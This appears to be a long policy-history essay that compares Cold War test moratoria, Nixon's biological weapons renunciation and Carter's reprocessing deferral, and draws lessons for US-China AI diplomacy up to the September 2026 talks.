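The moratorium had no signed text and no inspectors. State Department records show that many American officials came to fear it gave the Soviet Union exactly what it wanted. Once the United States had stopped testing without inspections, Soviet negotiators had less reason to accept them. The bargaining objection is stronger against the moratorium than against a mere statement of willingness, because the Americans had already conceded part of what they were negotiating over.

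Verification was also harder than the experts had thought. Their estimates for underground explosions relied on a single test. New data from the American tests of autumn 1958 showed that the proposed network would provide 80 to 90 percent confidence only for explosions of 20 kilotons and above, rather than the 5 kilotons first estimated. Soviet negotiators saw the new figures as a ploy to escape a ban, and a second meeting of experts in December 1959 ended without agreement.

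On 29 December, Eisenhower (1959) said in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the moratorium would expire in two days. The United States would then be free to test, but would announce any resumption first. It did not resume testing for another 20 months. In early 1960 the two sides came closer to a treaty banning only explosions large enough for seismographs to detect reliably. They could not agree on how to handle smaller ones, and in May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which hurt the talks further.

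Eisenhower had addressed his offer to countries that had already tested nuclear weapons, which left out France, and Dulles had doubted that the French would go along with a halt. France exploded its first device in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and tested three more by April 1961. Since France was in NATO, Soviet officials could complain that the West was still testing while asking the Soviet Union to refrain. The Americans and British had no easy answer, because they could not make France stop.

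The 1963 treaty did not solve this problem. France refused to join and tested in the atmosphere until 1974. China, which first tested in 1964, continued until 1980. The original parties could tolerate this because two small new arsenals did not cancel the advantage their own arsenals gave them.

The Soviet Union ended the moratorium with a broadcast on 30 August 1961, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. By 5 September it had carried out three tests, and President John F. Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume. Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet negotiator, later explained that the United States was ahead in weapons development and the Soviet Union could not let it keep this advantage. Chinese commentators make a similar objection to freezing AI development while the United States leads.

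The Soviet Union must have prepared during the moratorium, because it tested three times within a week of the announcement. The United States did not start atmospheric tests until 25 April 1962, partly because Kennedy's advisers disagreed and Macmillan was reluctant to lend the British-controlled test site on Christmas Island. But American officials had also worried since 1958 that scientists would leave the weapons laboratories during a long halt. An AI pause could fail as the test moratorium did if a government kept its researchers and chips ready, then began a large training run as soon as it chose to leave. Inspectors who looked only for training runs would have nothing to report beforehand.

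The resumption also made the next halt harder to arrange. In November 1961 Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused to promise that the United States would not test before a treaty existed, because the Soviet Union had broken the last such arrangement. The administration also rejected an Indian proposal at the UN for a complete ban without inspections.

### Kennedy's promise and the 1963 treaty

The next attempt began with a misunderstanding. In 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean had two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets apparently concluded that the United States would accept two to four inspections a year on Soviet soil. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting this supposed offer. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned eight to ten, and Dean's aide confirmed the higher figure. Private hints are useful because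 a government can deny them later, but this one led Khrushchev to make a concession that the Americans then rejected.

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech quotes him as saying, "We will not be the first to resume." He also announced that high-level talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow.

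Kennedy gave up little militarily by making the promise. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, an internal account of that summer, he made it partly because his government expected a new series of Soviet tests soon and would not be ready for its own atmospheric tests until the summer of 1964. If the Soviet Union tested first, he would be free to follow. The promise covered only atmospheric tests, so underground tests could continue, although *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (Bunn, 2023) describes a unilateral end to American nuclear testing until a treaty.

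The speech carried some political risk. The Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech* notes that the Columbus Dispatch called it an "appeasement cue". But Kennedy still risked and gave up little by making it, and if it persuaded Khrushchev, that is some evidence against the view that only signals involving serious risk or sacrifice can reassure a rival.

The Soviet reaction was warm. The government stopped jamming the radio broadcast of the speech and printed the full text in its main newspapers. Within ten days the two countries had agreed to set up a hotline, though the Soviet Union had already accepted the idea in April. Khrushchev told the American envoy, Averell Harriman, that the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, but he said this the day after the negotiators had initialled the treaty, when he had good reason to be generous.

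Kennedy's speech probably did not start the talks, because Kennedy, Khrushchev and Macmillan had already agreed to them in private letters. Kennedy's officials still expected little. Three days after the speech, Harriman was not optimistic, and said that if the Soviets were likely to refuse, the Americans should either stay at home or treat the trip as a propaganda exercise. State Department records show that officials took a partial ban considerably more seriously after Khrushchev gave a speech on 2 July offering to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. His speech may therefore have done as much to convince the Americans as Kennedy's did to convince the Soviets.

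The Moscow talks began on 15 July. Khrushchev immediately withdrew his offer of two or three inspections, which ended any hope of banning underground tests as well. The negotiators turned to the partial ban and initialled it on 25 July. The three governments signed it on 5 August, eight weeks after Kennedy's speech, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but the arms race continued. When the treaty took effect on 10 October, the American military and the Atomic Energy Commission were already preparing more powerful underground tests.

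### Osgood's method and Etzioni's experiment

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, had already proposed a method for this kind of exchange. He thought rivals in an arms race respond to each other so promptly that one of them could reverse the process. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports a talk in which he suggested withdrawing from some foreign bases, or changing America's early-warning system to work in both directions, which would show that the United States did not mean to strike first. His 1962 book called the method GRIT, short for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction.

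A government following GRIT announces a small peaceful step in advance, says that it is part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the other side to respond. Bunn explains that the step should be large enough to notice but too small to endanger the country that takes it. The invitation should not demand any particular response, because a suspicious rival would probably think the demand excessive. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be riskier. If it does not, the government keeps taking small steps for a considerable time. It answers hostile acts firmly enough to avoid looking weak, while staying open to cooperation. Under Osgood's rules, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), the steps should also vary in kind and place, and the opponent should not be able to predict them.

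Any one of these steps would be small enough for an insincere government to copy, so on Kydd's theory it would not show that a government was sincere. Osgood relied instead on a long series of steps, which adds up to a larger sacrifice. A government that meant to exploit its rival would presumably lose patience with the series.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later interpreted the events of 1963 as a trial of this approach in *The Kennedy Experiment*, and a fair amount of evidence supports him. Khrushchev reportedly halted production of strategic bombers five days after the speech. In the following months, both governments announced cuts in military spending and in the production of bomb material, as well as small troop withdrawals in central Europe. They did this without detailed negotiation or verification, and Khrushchev called it "a policy of reciprocal example".

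By autumn the exchange was slowing. Etzioni gives several reasons, including complaints from allies, especially West Germany, and the coming election year. He also argues that the approach had worked too well, because the Soviet Union had begun to offer its own initiatives and Washington had to keep matching them or spoil the mood.

It is less clear that anyone was conducting an experiment. Bunn writes that Kennedy's initiative drew on Osgood's ideas, but McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Etzioni's interpretation does not require Kennedy to have read Osgood. But Kennedy's team had consulted the Soviets informally before the speech, so the speech was hardly unpredictable. Khrushchev also responded quickly, so the events of 1963 did not test Osgood's advice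 to persist without a response. Eisenhower came closer to testing it in November 1958, when he continued his halt despite the latest Soviet tests.

### Other explanations for the treaty

Eight months before Kennedy's speech, the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two countries close to nuclear war. When it ended, both leaders wrote of renewing their efforts at arms control. If the crisis made both men more afraid of catastrophe, each would have needed less trust in the other to stop testing. It probably made them more willing to compromise, but it did not settle the argument over inspections, which was still deadlocked the following spring.

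The limits of detection help explain why the negotiators left underground tests out of the ban. Countries could detect atmospheric tests from outside. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Concerning Resumption of Nuclear Tests* shows that in August 1956 the United States publicly reported a Soviet explosion that Moscow had not announced. A ban on atmospheric tests therefore needed no inspectors on Soviet territory, whereas a seismic signal from underground could come from a bomb or an earthquake. Excluding underground tests allowed the negotiators to avoid the dispute over inspections that had blocked them for five years.

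But this does not explain why they succeeded in 1963. The Americans and British had offered a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961 and proposed a draft covering all three environments in August 1962, when detection was no obstacle either. Khrushchev's interests had changed more than the technology had. Harriman suspected that Khrushchev's main concern was his quarrel with China. A treaty that most of the world joined would isolate China, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks. The United States and the Soviet Union had also carried out atmospheric tests since 1961, so they had less to learn from further tests.

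Because all these causes were present at once, nobody can say how much the speech contributed. It seems most likely to have helped Khrushchev defend an agreement he already had other reasons to want.

Governments may face the same choice with AI that negotiators faced in 1963. They could reach an agreement sooner by limiting only what they can observe from outside, such as the largest data centres. The parties would then put more effort into whatever the treaty left out, as the parties to the 1963 treaty did with underground tests. For AI, that would probably include research on better algorithms.

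### The Soviet halt of 1985 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev gave Osgood's advice about persistence a harder test. He halted all Soviet nuclear tests from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times, but the United States did not join. In 1986 he also let a private group of American scientists install seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site, which would have made cheating harder.

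The Reagan administration refused to join the Soviet halt. It said the Soviet Union had stepped up testing just beforehand, much as Eisenhower had said in 1958. It also doubted that it could verify a ban, and said the United States needed to test as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. American scientists carried out more than 20 tests during the Soviet halt, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

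This halt lasted longer than the Soviet halt of 1958, and there was better evidence that it was real. But the administration wanted to keep testing even if the Soviet Union stopped, as a player in a prisoner's dilemma would, so Gorbachev could have made his sincerity completely clear and still received the same answer.

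## American renunciations of biological weapons (1969) and plutonium reprocessing (1977)

Gorbachev kept asking the United States to join his halt, but two earlier American presidents had acted without making their restraint depend on how other countries responded. In November 1969 Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons, and less than two and a half years later governments signed a treaty banning them. In April 1977 Jimmy Carter put off the commercial reprocessing of nuclear fuel, hoping that other countries would reconsider it too, but France, Britain and Japan went ahead. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty while secretly enlarging its own programme, so Nixon's decision was less successful than it appears when compared with Carter's.

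### Why Nixon's officials thought the weapons added little

Biological weapons use germs or toxins from living things to harm people, animals or crops. In 1969 the United States had stocks of agents that could kill people, incapacitate them or destroy crops. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review that spring, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

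In October, National Security Council staff summarised the findings. Germs are cheap, and a small amount can infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody can be sure where they will spread or how well they will work. Retaliating with them would be slow, because a country would need time to notice it had been attacked and its own germs would then need time to infect the enemy. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, both sides would use nuclear weapons anyway. The staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility". Incapacitating agents seemed useful mainly against a poor country that could not defend itself or retaliate.

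The staff set out four choices for the United States: keep a full arsenal, keep only incapacitating agents, do research for both attack and defence, or do research for defence alone. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured the last, which was also the only choice that would let the United States support Britain's draft treaty.

Domestic politics made the decision more attractive. Critics at home and abroad were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and Susan Wright suggests that Nixon's decision was partly a compromise with them. He gave up the weapons with the least military value but kept the tear gas and herbicides.

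*Biological warfare*, a book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, points out that Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of work on the weapons had finally succeeded. His officials doubted that a country with nuclear weapons had any use for biological ones. That was a strategic judgement, and another government could disagree with it.

On 25 November Nixon renounced all biological warfare and limited American research to defence. In his written statement, published in the Public Papers of the Presidents as *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he assured Americans that this would not leave them vulnerable to surprise by an enemy who did not show the same restraint. In terms of the payoff table, he thought P − S was close to zero, meaning that the United States would lose almost nothing by stopping while the Soviet Union carried on, and so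 needed almost no confidence in Soviet restraint.

This made the decision easy but also a weak signal. An American president who planned to exploit the Soviet Union in other ways would have been just as willing to scrap weapons he considered useless. His order also left some room for suspicion, because the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) permitted research into the offensive aspects of biological agents where defence required it. A laboratory designing a vaccine against a weapon may have to study how the weapon would work, and an outsider could easily mistake that research for weapons development.

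### The treaty that Britain had already drafted

Britain had proposed its convention in the summer of 1969, before Nixon's announcement. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) said that only Canada had supported it until then, that the United States now did too, and that he hoped others would follow.

Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies cared about much more. The United States held about 30,000 tons of lethal chemical agents, and Nixon kept the right to retaliate with them. A treaty covering both kinds would have had to wait until governments were ready to give up chemical weapons, which took another two decades. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet programme, recalls in slides for a University of Maryland (2013) presentation that the United States had opposed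 a separate treaty in 1967 and 1968. The Soviet Union opposed one until 1971.

The two superpowers negotiated the final text. The *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological (Biological) and Toxin Weapons* (1972), usually called the Biological Weapons Convention, commits its members "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce or keep germs for use as weapons. Governments began signing it on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

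The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Americans and Soviets removed a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification from the British draft. The British provisions were modest, relying mostly on the UN to investigate complaints, but the final text was weaker. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

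American officials had reasons to accept this. They already believed that a secret germ programme would be almost impossible to detect. They had also decided to give up the weapons with or without a treaty, so an unenforceable one required nothing new of them.

France abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the convention, partly because it found the controls inadequate. In June 1972 it banned biological weapons under its own law instead. China called the convention a "sham". Both countries joined in 1984.

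### What the Soviet Union did

At the end of 1971, about four months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its programme. The Soviet Union had been working on germ weapons since 1928, so Nixon's decision did not start the programme. But *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) says the Soviet Union did "essentially the opposite" of what Nixon did, at almost the same time as he closed the American programme.

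A few leading scientists gave the immediate push. In 1971 they wrote to the Central Committee that molecular genetics could produce weapons that older methods of breeding germs could not, such as antibiotic-resistant plague. Leitenberg thinks they mainly wanted money for a neglected field, and the Defence Ministry was not enthusiastic. He also thinks Soviet officials saw a chance to gain an advantage because the Americans had just given up biological weapons.

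The expanded programme had 40 to 50 facilities, many of them in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug maker. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready for war, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them, but its stockpile still consisted of older strains without genetic modification, and its bombers could reach no part of the United States except Alaska. Leitenberg found no evidence of the germ-carrying intercontinental missile that others have described.

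It is hard to see what the Soviet Union gained from this. Leitenberg could not find out what the military meant to do with the weapons, or whether the Central Committee ever discussed it. A rival may continue after another country stops because its officials expect an advantage or because its scientists and factory managers want the work, and either reason was enough to defeat the treaty.

The Soviet programme also learned from the abandoned American one. Virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in American work from before 1969, and American publications had included designs for small bombs for scattering germs. Chinese AI companies similarly draw on published American research, as ChinaTalk noted.

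### How the programme came out

Soviet officials protected the secret partly by withholding information from their own people. At one virus institute, only 30 of the 4,200 staff had clearance to know that the work was for attack. When the convention took effect, Pravda reported the news but left out the two treaty articles that set out what members had promised.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations suspected a violation and protested six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats accused them of harming the convention and détente. The convention gave the American government no right to inspect the laboratory.

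The proof came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. He described the programme to British and American officials, and in May 1990 their governments formally protested. Ken Alibek, the deputy director of Biopreparat, brought the Soviet Foreign Ministry a written denial. In Alibek's account, the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, said he knew that "none of what is written here is true".

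American and British leaders and diplomats raised the Soviet biological weapons programme with Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times up to July 1991. Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew about the programme, yet he repeatedly denied that it existed. Leitenberg blames his political weakness in those years and officials who lied even to him. Gorbachev had also let American scientists install seismic instruments near his main nuclear test site, so his openness about nuclear testing was little evidence of openness about biological weapons.

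Under American pressure, Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. In September a Russian deputy foreign minister publicly acknowledged the violation, and Russia agreed to visits with "unlimited access", samples and interviews, as the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. The visits began that year but soon stalled. Russia insisted on visits to American and British sites in return, then demanded agreement on rules and definitions before anyone could enter its military laboratories. The talks ended in 1996, and in 2014 Leitenberg reported that the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

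From 1995 to 2001, members of the convention negotiated a protocol that would have added verification. The United States rejected the draft in 2001 and left the negotiations.

### How much the renunciation caused

Nixon's decision ended the American programme. The United States destroyed its stocks by 1972 and converted its weapons facilities to other work. This would have been worthwhile even if no treaty had followed, because a country without biological weapons cannot use them or have an accident with them.

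The renunciation's role in bringing about the treaty is less clear. Britain had already written a draft, but Nixon could hardly have supported it while keeping an arsenal it would ban. The renunciation removed that obstacle and gave the draft a powerful supporter. But the Soviet Union took more than a year to change its position, and the available records do not show that Nixon's example persuaded it. Soviet leaders may instead have seen that a treaty without inspections would restrict only countries that meant to obey it.

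Nixon could instead have promised to destroy the stocks once the Soviet Union accepted inspections. That would have preserved some bargaining power, but probably not much, because the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons to deter an American germ attack and its officials were very reluctant to let foreigners into military sites. The American programme would have continued in the meantime.

The United States also contradicted its own signal. From about 1965 the FBI and the Army had been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence, and after the president renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they used a double agent to claim that America was continuing a secret germ weapons programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

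Historians disagree about whether the deception did any harm. In their 2012 book, Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote that it "may have led" to the expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg, who had interviewed Soviet officials and scientists, told Congress that the operation had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The operation does not appear in the Central Committee papers, but these date from 1986 onwards, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. Its absence from all surviving accounts of the scientists' 1971 memorandum is stronger evidence. The deception was probably not the main cause of the decision to violate the treaty, but it gave Soviet officials something to cite when they told their scientists that the Americans were doing the same.

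American officials tried to show that they had ended their biological weapons program by inviting Soviet ministers to see the converted facilities, but the ministers were dismissive. Even a willing inspector would have struggled to confirm that such a large country had no secret laboratory.

### Ford and Carter on reprocessing

The second American example concerns reprocessing, a technology that companies expected to make money from. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Workers chop up the fuel, dissolve it in acid and use solvents to draw out the plutonium, which makes up about 1 percent of the used fuel. The plutonium can then fuel a reactor or a bomb. Once separated, plutonium is much easier to steal than used fuel, which is so radioactive that a thief could hardly handle it.

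For years the American government had encouraged the plutonium reprocessing industry. Then in May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium it had separated from the fuel of a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Other countries were planning to buy reprocessing plants from France and West Germany.

On 28 October 1976, five days before the presidential election, Gerald Ford announced that commercial reprocessing should not go ahead in the United States unless there was good reason to think the world could overcome the risk of proliferation. He also asked other governments not to export reprocessing and enrichment technology for at least three years.

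After beating Ford, Carter went further. On 7 April 1977 he deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely and refused federal money for a nearly finished plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, on which its owners had spent roughly $250 million. The plant could have separated about 15 tonnes of plutonium a year from 1,500 tonnes of fuel. International inspectors treat 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb, so a year's output would have been enough for almost 1,900 bombs. A 1 percent error in the plant's accounts would have hidden enough plutonium for 18 bombs.

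Errors of that size do happen. In 2005 the operators of Thorp, a British plant, discovered that dissolved fuel containing about 160 kilograms of plutonium had leaked inside the building. None of it had been stolen, but the leak had gone on for months without anyone noticing that the plutonium was missing.

Carter's restraint covered only civilian plants. The American government kept separating plutonium for weapons, which made his appeal easier to dismiss. He also told reporters he was not trying to impose his will on Japan, France, Britain and Germany, which had less fuel of their own. He hoped they would join him in seeking a worldwide understanding of the danger, but they knew he did not intend to punish them if they continued reprocessing.

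### The countries that went ahead

In October 1977, at Carter's suggestion, dozens of countries began the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a study of how to produce nuclear power without helping more countries to build bombs. The participants agreed beforehand that its findings would be technical and non-binding. When the study ended in February 1980, they had found no technical way to make reprocessing safe from misuse, and they left each country to choose according to its own needs. Governments that wanted to continue reprocessing could therefore say that they had taken part in good faith and that the study's findings did not include a call to stop.

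France expanded reprocessing at La Hague. In the late 1970s foreign electricity companies, especially Japanese and German ones, signed contracts that paid for a new plant there. La Hague can now reprocess about 1,700 tonnes of fuel a year, slightly more than Barnwell was built for.

Britain held a public inquiry into Thorp in 1977. The judge in charge, Roger Parker, rejected the American position, arguing that if Britain refused to reprocess fuel for other countries, they would have more reason to build plants of their own. Parliament approved Thorp in 1978, and Japanese and European customers paid for much of it. The plant opened in 1994.

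Japan had almost finished a reprocessing plant at Tokai when Carter made his announcement. Japan's reactors burned fuel enriched in America, and an agreement between the two countries required American consent to reprocess it. Carter could have refused, but in September 1977 he let Japan reprocess up to 99 tonnes over two years while the international study went on. Japan imports nearly all its fuel, and its leaders saw plutonium as a way to become less dependent on imports. American negotiators later extended the permission, and in 1988 a new agreement gave Japan advance consent for decades.

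Ford's request about exports was more successful. In December 1976 France said it would sign no more contracts to export reprocessing plants, and in 1978 it withdrew from a deal to build one in Pakistan. West Germany made a similar announcement in 1977 but kept an existing agreement with Brazil. Ford's statement was only one cause, because exporters had been discussing common rules since 1975 in response to the Indian test, and Washington was pressing them hard in private. Still, France was willing to stop selling plants while it enlarged its own. It gave up a few sales, and in return fewer countries would be able to make plutonium.

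### Did America lose anything of value?

On 8 October 1981 Ronald Reagan lifted the ban, but said private companies would have to pay for any new plants, and none did. The owners of the Barnwell plant would not finish it without government help, and it closed at the end of 1983 having never reprocessed spent fuel.

Critics of Carter's decision say investors stayed away because they expected another president to reverse the policy again. They also say the United States lost its skilled workers, customers and much of its influence over how other countries handle plutonium. The country now has around 90,000 tonnes of spent fuel and no permanent place to put it.

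The American reprocessing industry was already in trouble before Ford or Carter acted. The only commercial plant that had operated, at West Valley in New York, reprocessed about 640 tonnes of spent fuel in six years and closed in 1972. It left the government with a cleanup that has cost billions of dollars. General Electric built a second plant in Illinois and concluded in 1974 that it would not work. In March 1977 a study group sponsored by the Ford Foundation found that recycling plutonium would save little money at best.

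Later experience mostly supports that finding. Reprocessing made sense if uranium became scarce, or if countries built many breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume. Uranium stayed plentiful, and breeders proved expensive and unreliable. In 2003 Matthew Bunn and colleagues at Harvard estimated that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors would pay off only if uranium rose above $360 per kilogram, many times its price then. Thorp closed in 2018 when its contracts ran out. Britain has about 140 tonnes of civilian plutonium and decided in 2025 to turn it into a form suitable for burial. Japan began building a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in 1993, planned to finish it in 1997, and has postponed it more than 25 times.

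France has been more successful. It has run La Hague for decades and uses recycled plutonium in some of its reactors, but it still needs an underground site for the waste. On balance, the United States seems to have lost some expertise and influence, but not a profitable industry. Carter could not have been sure of this in 1977, and neither could his French and Japanese counterparts, who acted on what they expected plutonium to be worth.

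### Why one had a treaty and the other did not

Nixon and Carter each gave up little. Nixon's officials thought biological weapons were nearly worthless to a nuclear power, and reprocessing was already losing money when Carter deferred it. This helps to explain why the United States was able to stop alone in both cases, but not why the two decisions had different results.

The biggest difference was that Nixon had a draft treaty to support. Governments that liked his example could sign the treaty, and those that refused had to explain why. Carter offered other governments a study whose conclusions they were free to ignore. No one had drafted a treaty to end civilian reprocessing, and drafting one would have been hard because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises its members' right to peaceful nuclear energy. Ford's request for a three-year halt to exports was closer to a negotiating position,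 and exporters partly complied.

In both cases, rivals thought they could gain by continuing. Soviet officials hoped biological weapons would give them a military advantage, while France and Britain wanted customers for reprocessing and Japan wanted a secure supply of energy. France, Britain and Japan could continue openly because they had not promised to stop. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but continued its weapons program, which it could hide because other countries could not inspect its laboratories.

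Reprocessing would have been easier to police than biological weapons. Reprocessing plants are huge and release krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments can detect from a distance, although a small secret plant might escape notice. A germ weapons laboratory can look exactly like a vaccine laboratory. In AI, large data centres would likewise be easier to monitor than research on algorithms. The Soviet biological weapons programme's own scientists did the most to expose it, which supports MIRI's proposal to interview AI researchers and protect those who report violations.

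The objection that speaking early weakens a president's bargaining position has little force against Nixon or Carter, because neither gave up much leverage. A threat to resume making biological weapons would have added little to the American nuclear threat, and French officials, who were looking for customers, had no reason to mind if the Barnwell reprocessing plant stayed closed. Frontier AI is far more valuable to the United States than either program was. A president who halted its development before negotiating would impress Beijing much more than Nixon impressed Moscow, but would also give up leverage that Nixon and Carter never had.

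## The United States and China on AI, 2023 to 2026

Nixon and Carter each stopped something before asking others to follow. Neither the United States nor China has stopped anything on AI or offered to, but the two governments have talked about it on and off since 2023. The United States reports two understandings about AI and weapons, one of which China has not confirmed. In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks of AI.

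### Woodside and Geneva

The first high-level talks on the dangers of AI took place in November 2023, when Xi Jinping met President Joe Biden in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up a channel between Beijing and Washington for AI emergencies. According to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai, the two presidents agreed to start a dialogue between their governments.

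American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes but was quickly disappointed. The Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back. Fudan's more positive account describes in-depth discussions of AI risks and global governance.

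Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a "trap". He also says they were less convinced than the Americans that AI would soon match people at every intellectual task, so losing control of it seemed abstract to them and not very relevant to how China was using AI. Scott Kennedy, who studies the Chinese economy at a Washington think tank, says China focuses on spreading AI through manufacturing, robotics and the rest of its economy.

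If Chinese officials feared a trap, as one of Sullivan's explanations suggests, an American offer to accept the same limits might have helped. Neither account of Geneva mentions such an offer, and American export controls were already limiting what China could buy. If Chinese officials instead thought the danger was remote, as his other explanation suggests, the offer would have achieved little, because a government that sees little danger keeps racing however much it trusts its rival.

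Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was as uninterested in racing as it sounded. He says Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and that leaders of China's top labs complain openly about having too little computing power to compete at the frontier. In his view, China fell behind because it lacked the means, not because it had chosen a different goal. Chinese diplomats would still have had a reason to play down China's ambitions, since a government that says it isn't racing can also argue that other countries should be the ones to stop.

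Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says some people in the American AI community find China's position so hard to believe that they wonder whether the country is hiding a project "in the mountains somewhere". Most insiders apparently take Beijing's instructions to its companies at face value, but the suspicion is not absurd, given the Soviet Union's secret germ weapons programme.

### The nuclear understanding of 2024

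Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The White House said they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over that decision, and an official Chinese summary included the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

The two governments had made little progress on nuclear weapons before the Lima understanding. Washington had spent months pressing for arms control talks while China built up its arsenal, which the Pentagon put at 500 operational warheads in 2023 and expected to exceed 1,000 by 2030. Brief talks had stalled. The Lima understanding was easier to reach because neither country had to give up a warhead or an AI model, and presumably neither president wanted a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without him. A government that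 meant to develop AI as fast as it could would have agreed just as readily, so the agreement revealed little about either side's intentions. It also gave neither side a way to check the other's command systems, which both keep secret.

Sullivan values it as "a breaking of the seal" because it showed the two countries could agree on something about AI. He told the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but says they took a far more laissez-faire view of AI and did not seem particularly interested. The two governments did not plan another round until the summer of 2026. Those talks would be the first on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

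### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, changed the administration's attitude. Officials and people in the industry regarded it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and healthcare systems. The Los Angeles Times reports that it alarmed both governments, and that American officials quietly explored reviving the emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. A senior official said the two countries already had such channels in other sensitive fields, but that nobody had yet decided what form this one would take.

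Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said at the time that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they believed the winner of the race would take everything. Policymakers who believe this can still accept an emergency channel, since it wouldn't slow either country's AI development.

After the summit, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. He said the two countries should promote AI development and "improve the governance of AI", according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. By September, American officials were saying that the dialogue must not lead to global governance.

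Commentators on each side distrusted the other's reasons for talking. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. Harding (2026), an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued in *Xi Comes to Washington* that a summit with few lasting agreements would not necessarily be a failure and that Trump should preserve American leverage.

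The bargaining objection has some force even for talks on risks, which involve no concessions, because some commentators in China saw the United States' request for them as a sign of weakness. But those commentators were not negotiating for China, and the Chinese government took part anyway.

### The September agreement in two versions

The weekend before Xi's visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials and focused on setting up the channel. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House's list, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the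 Chinese one.

| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |

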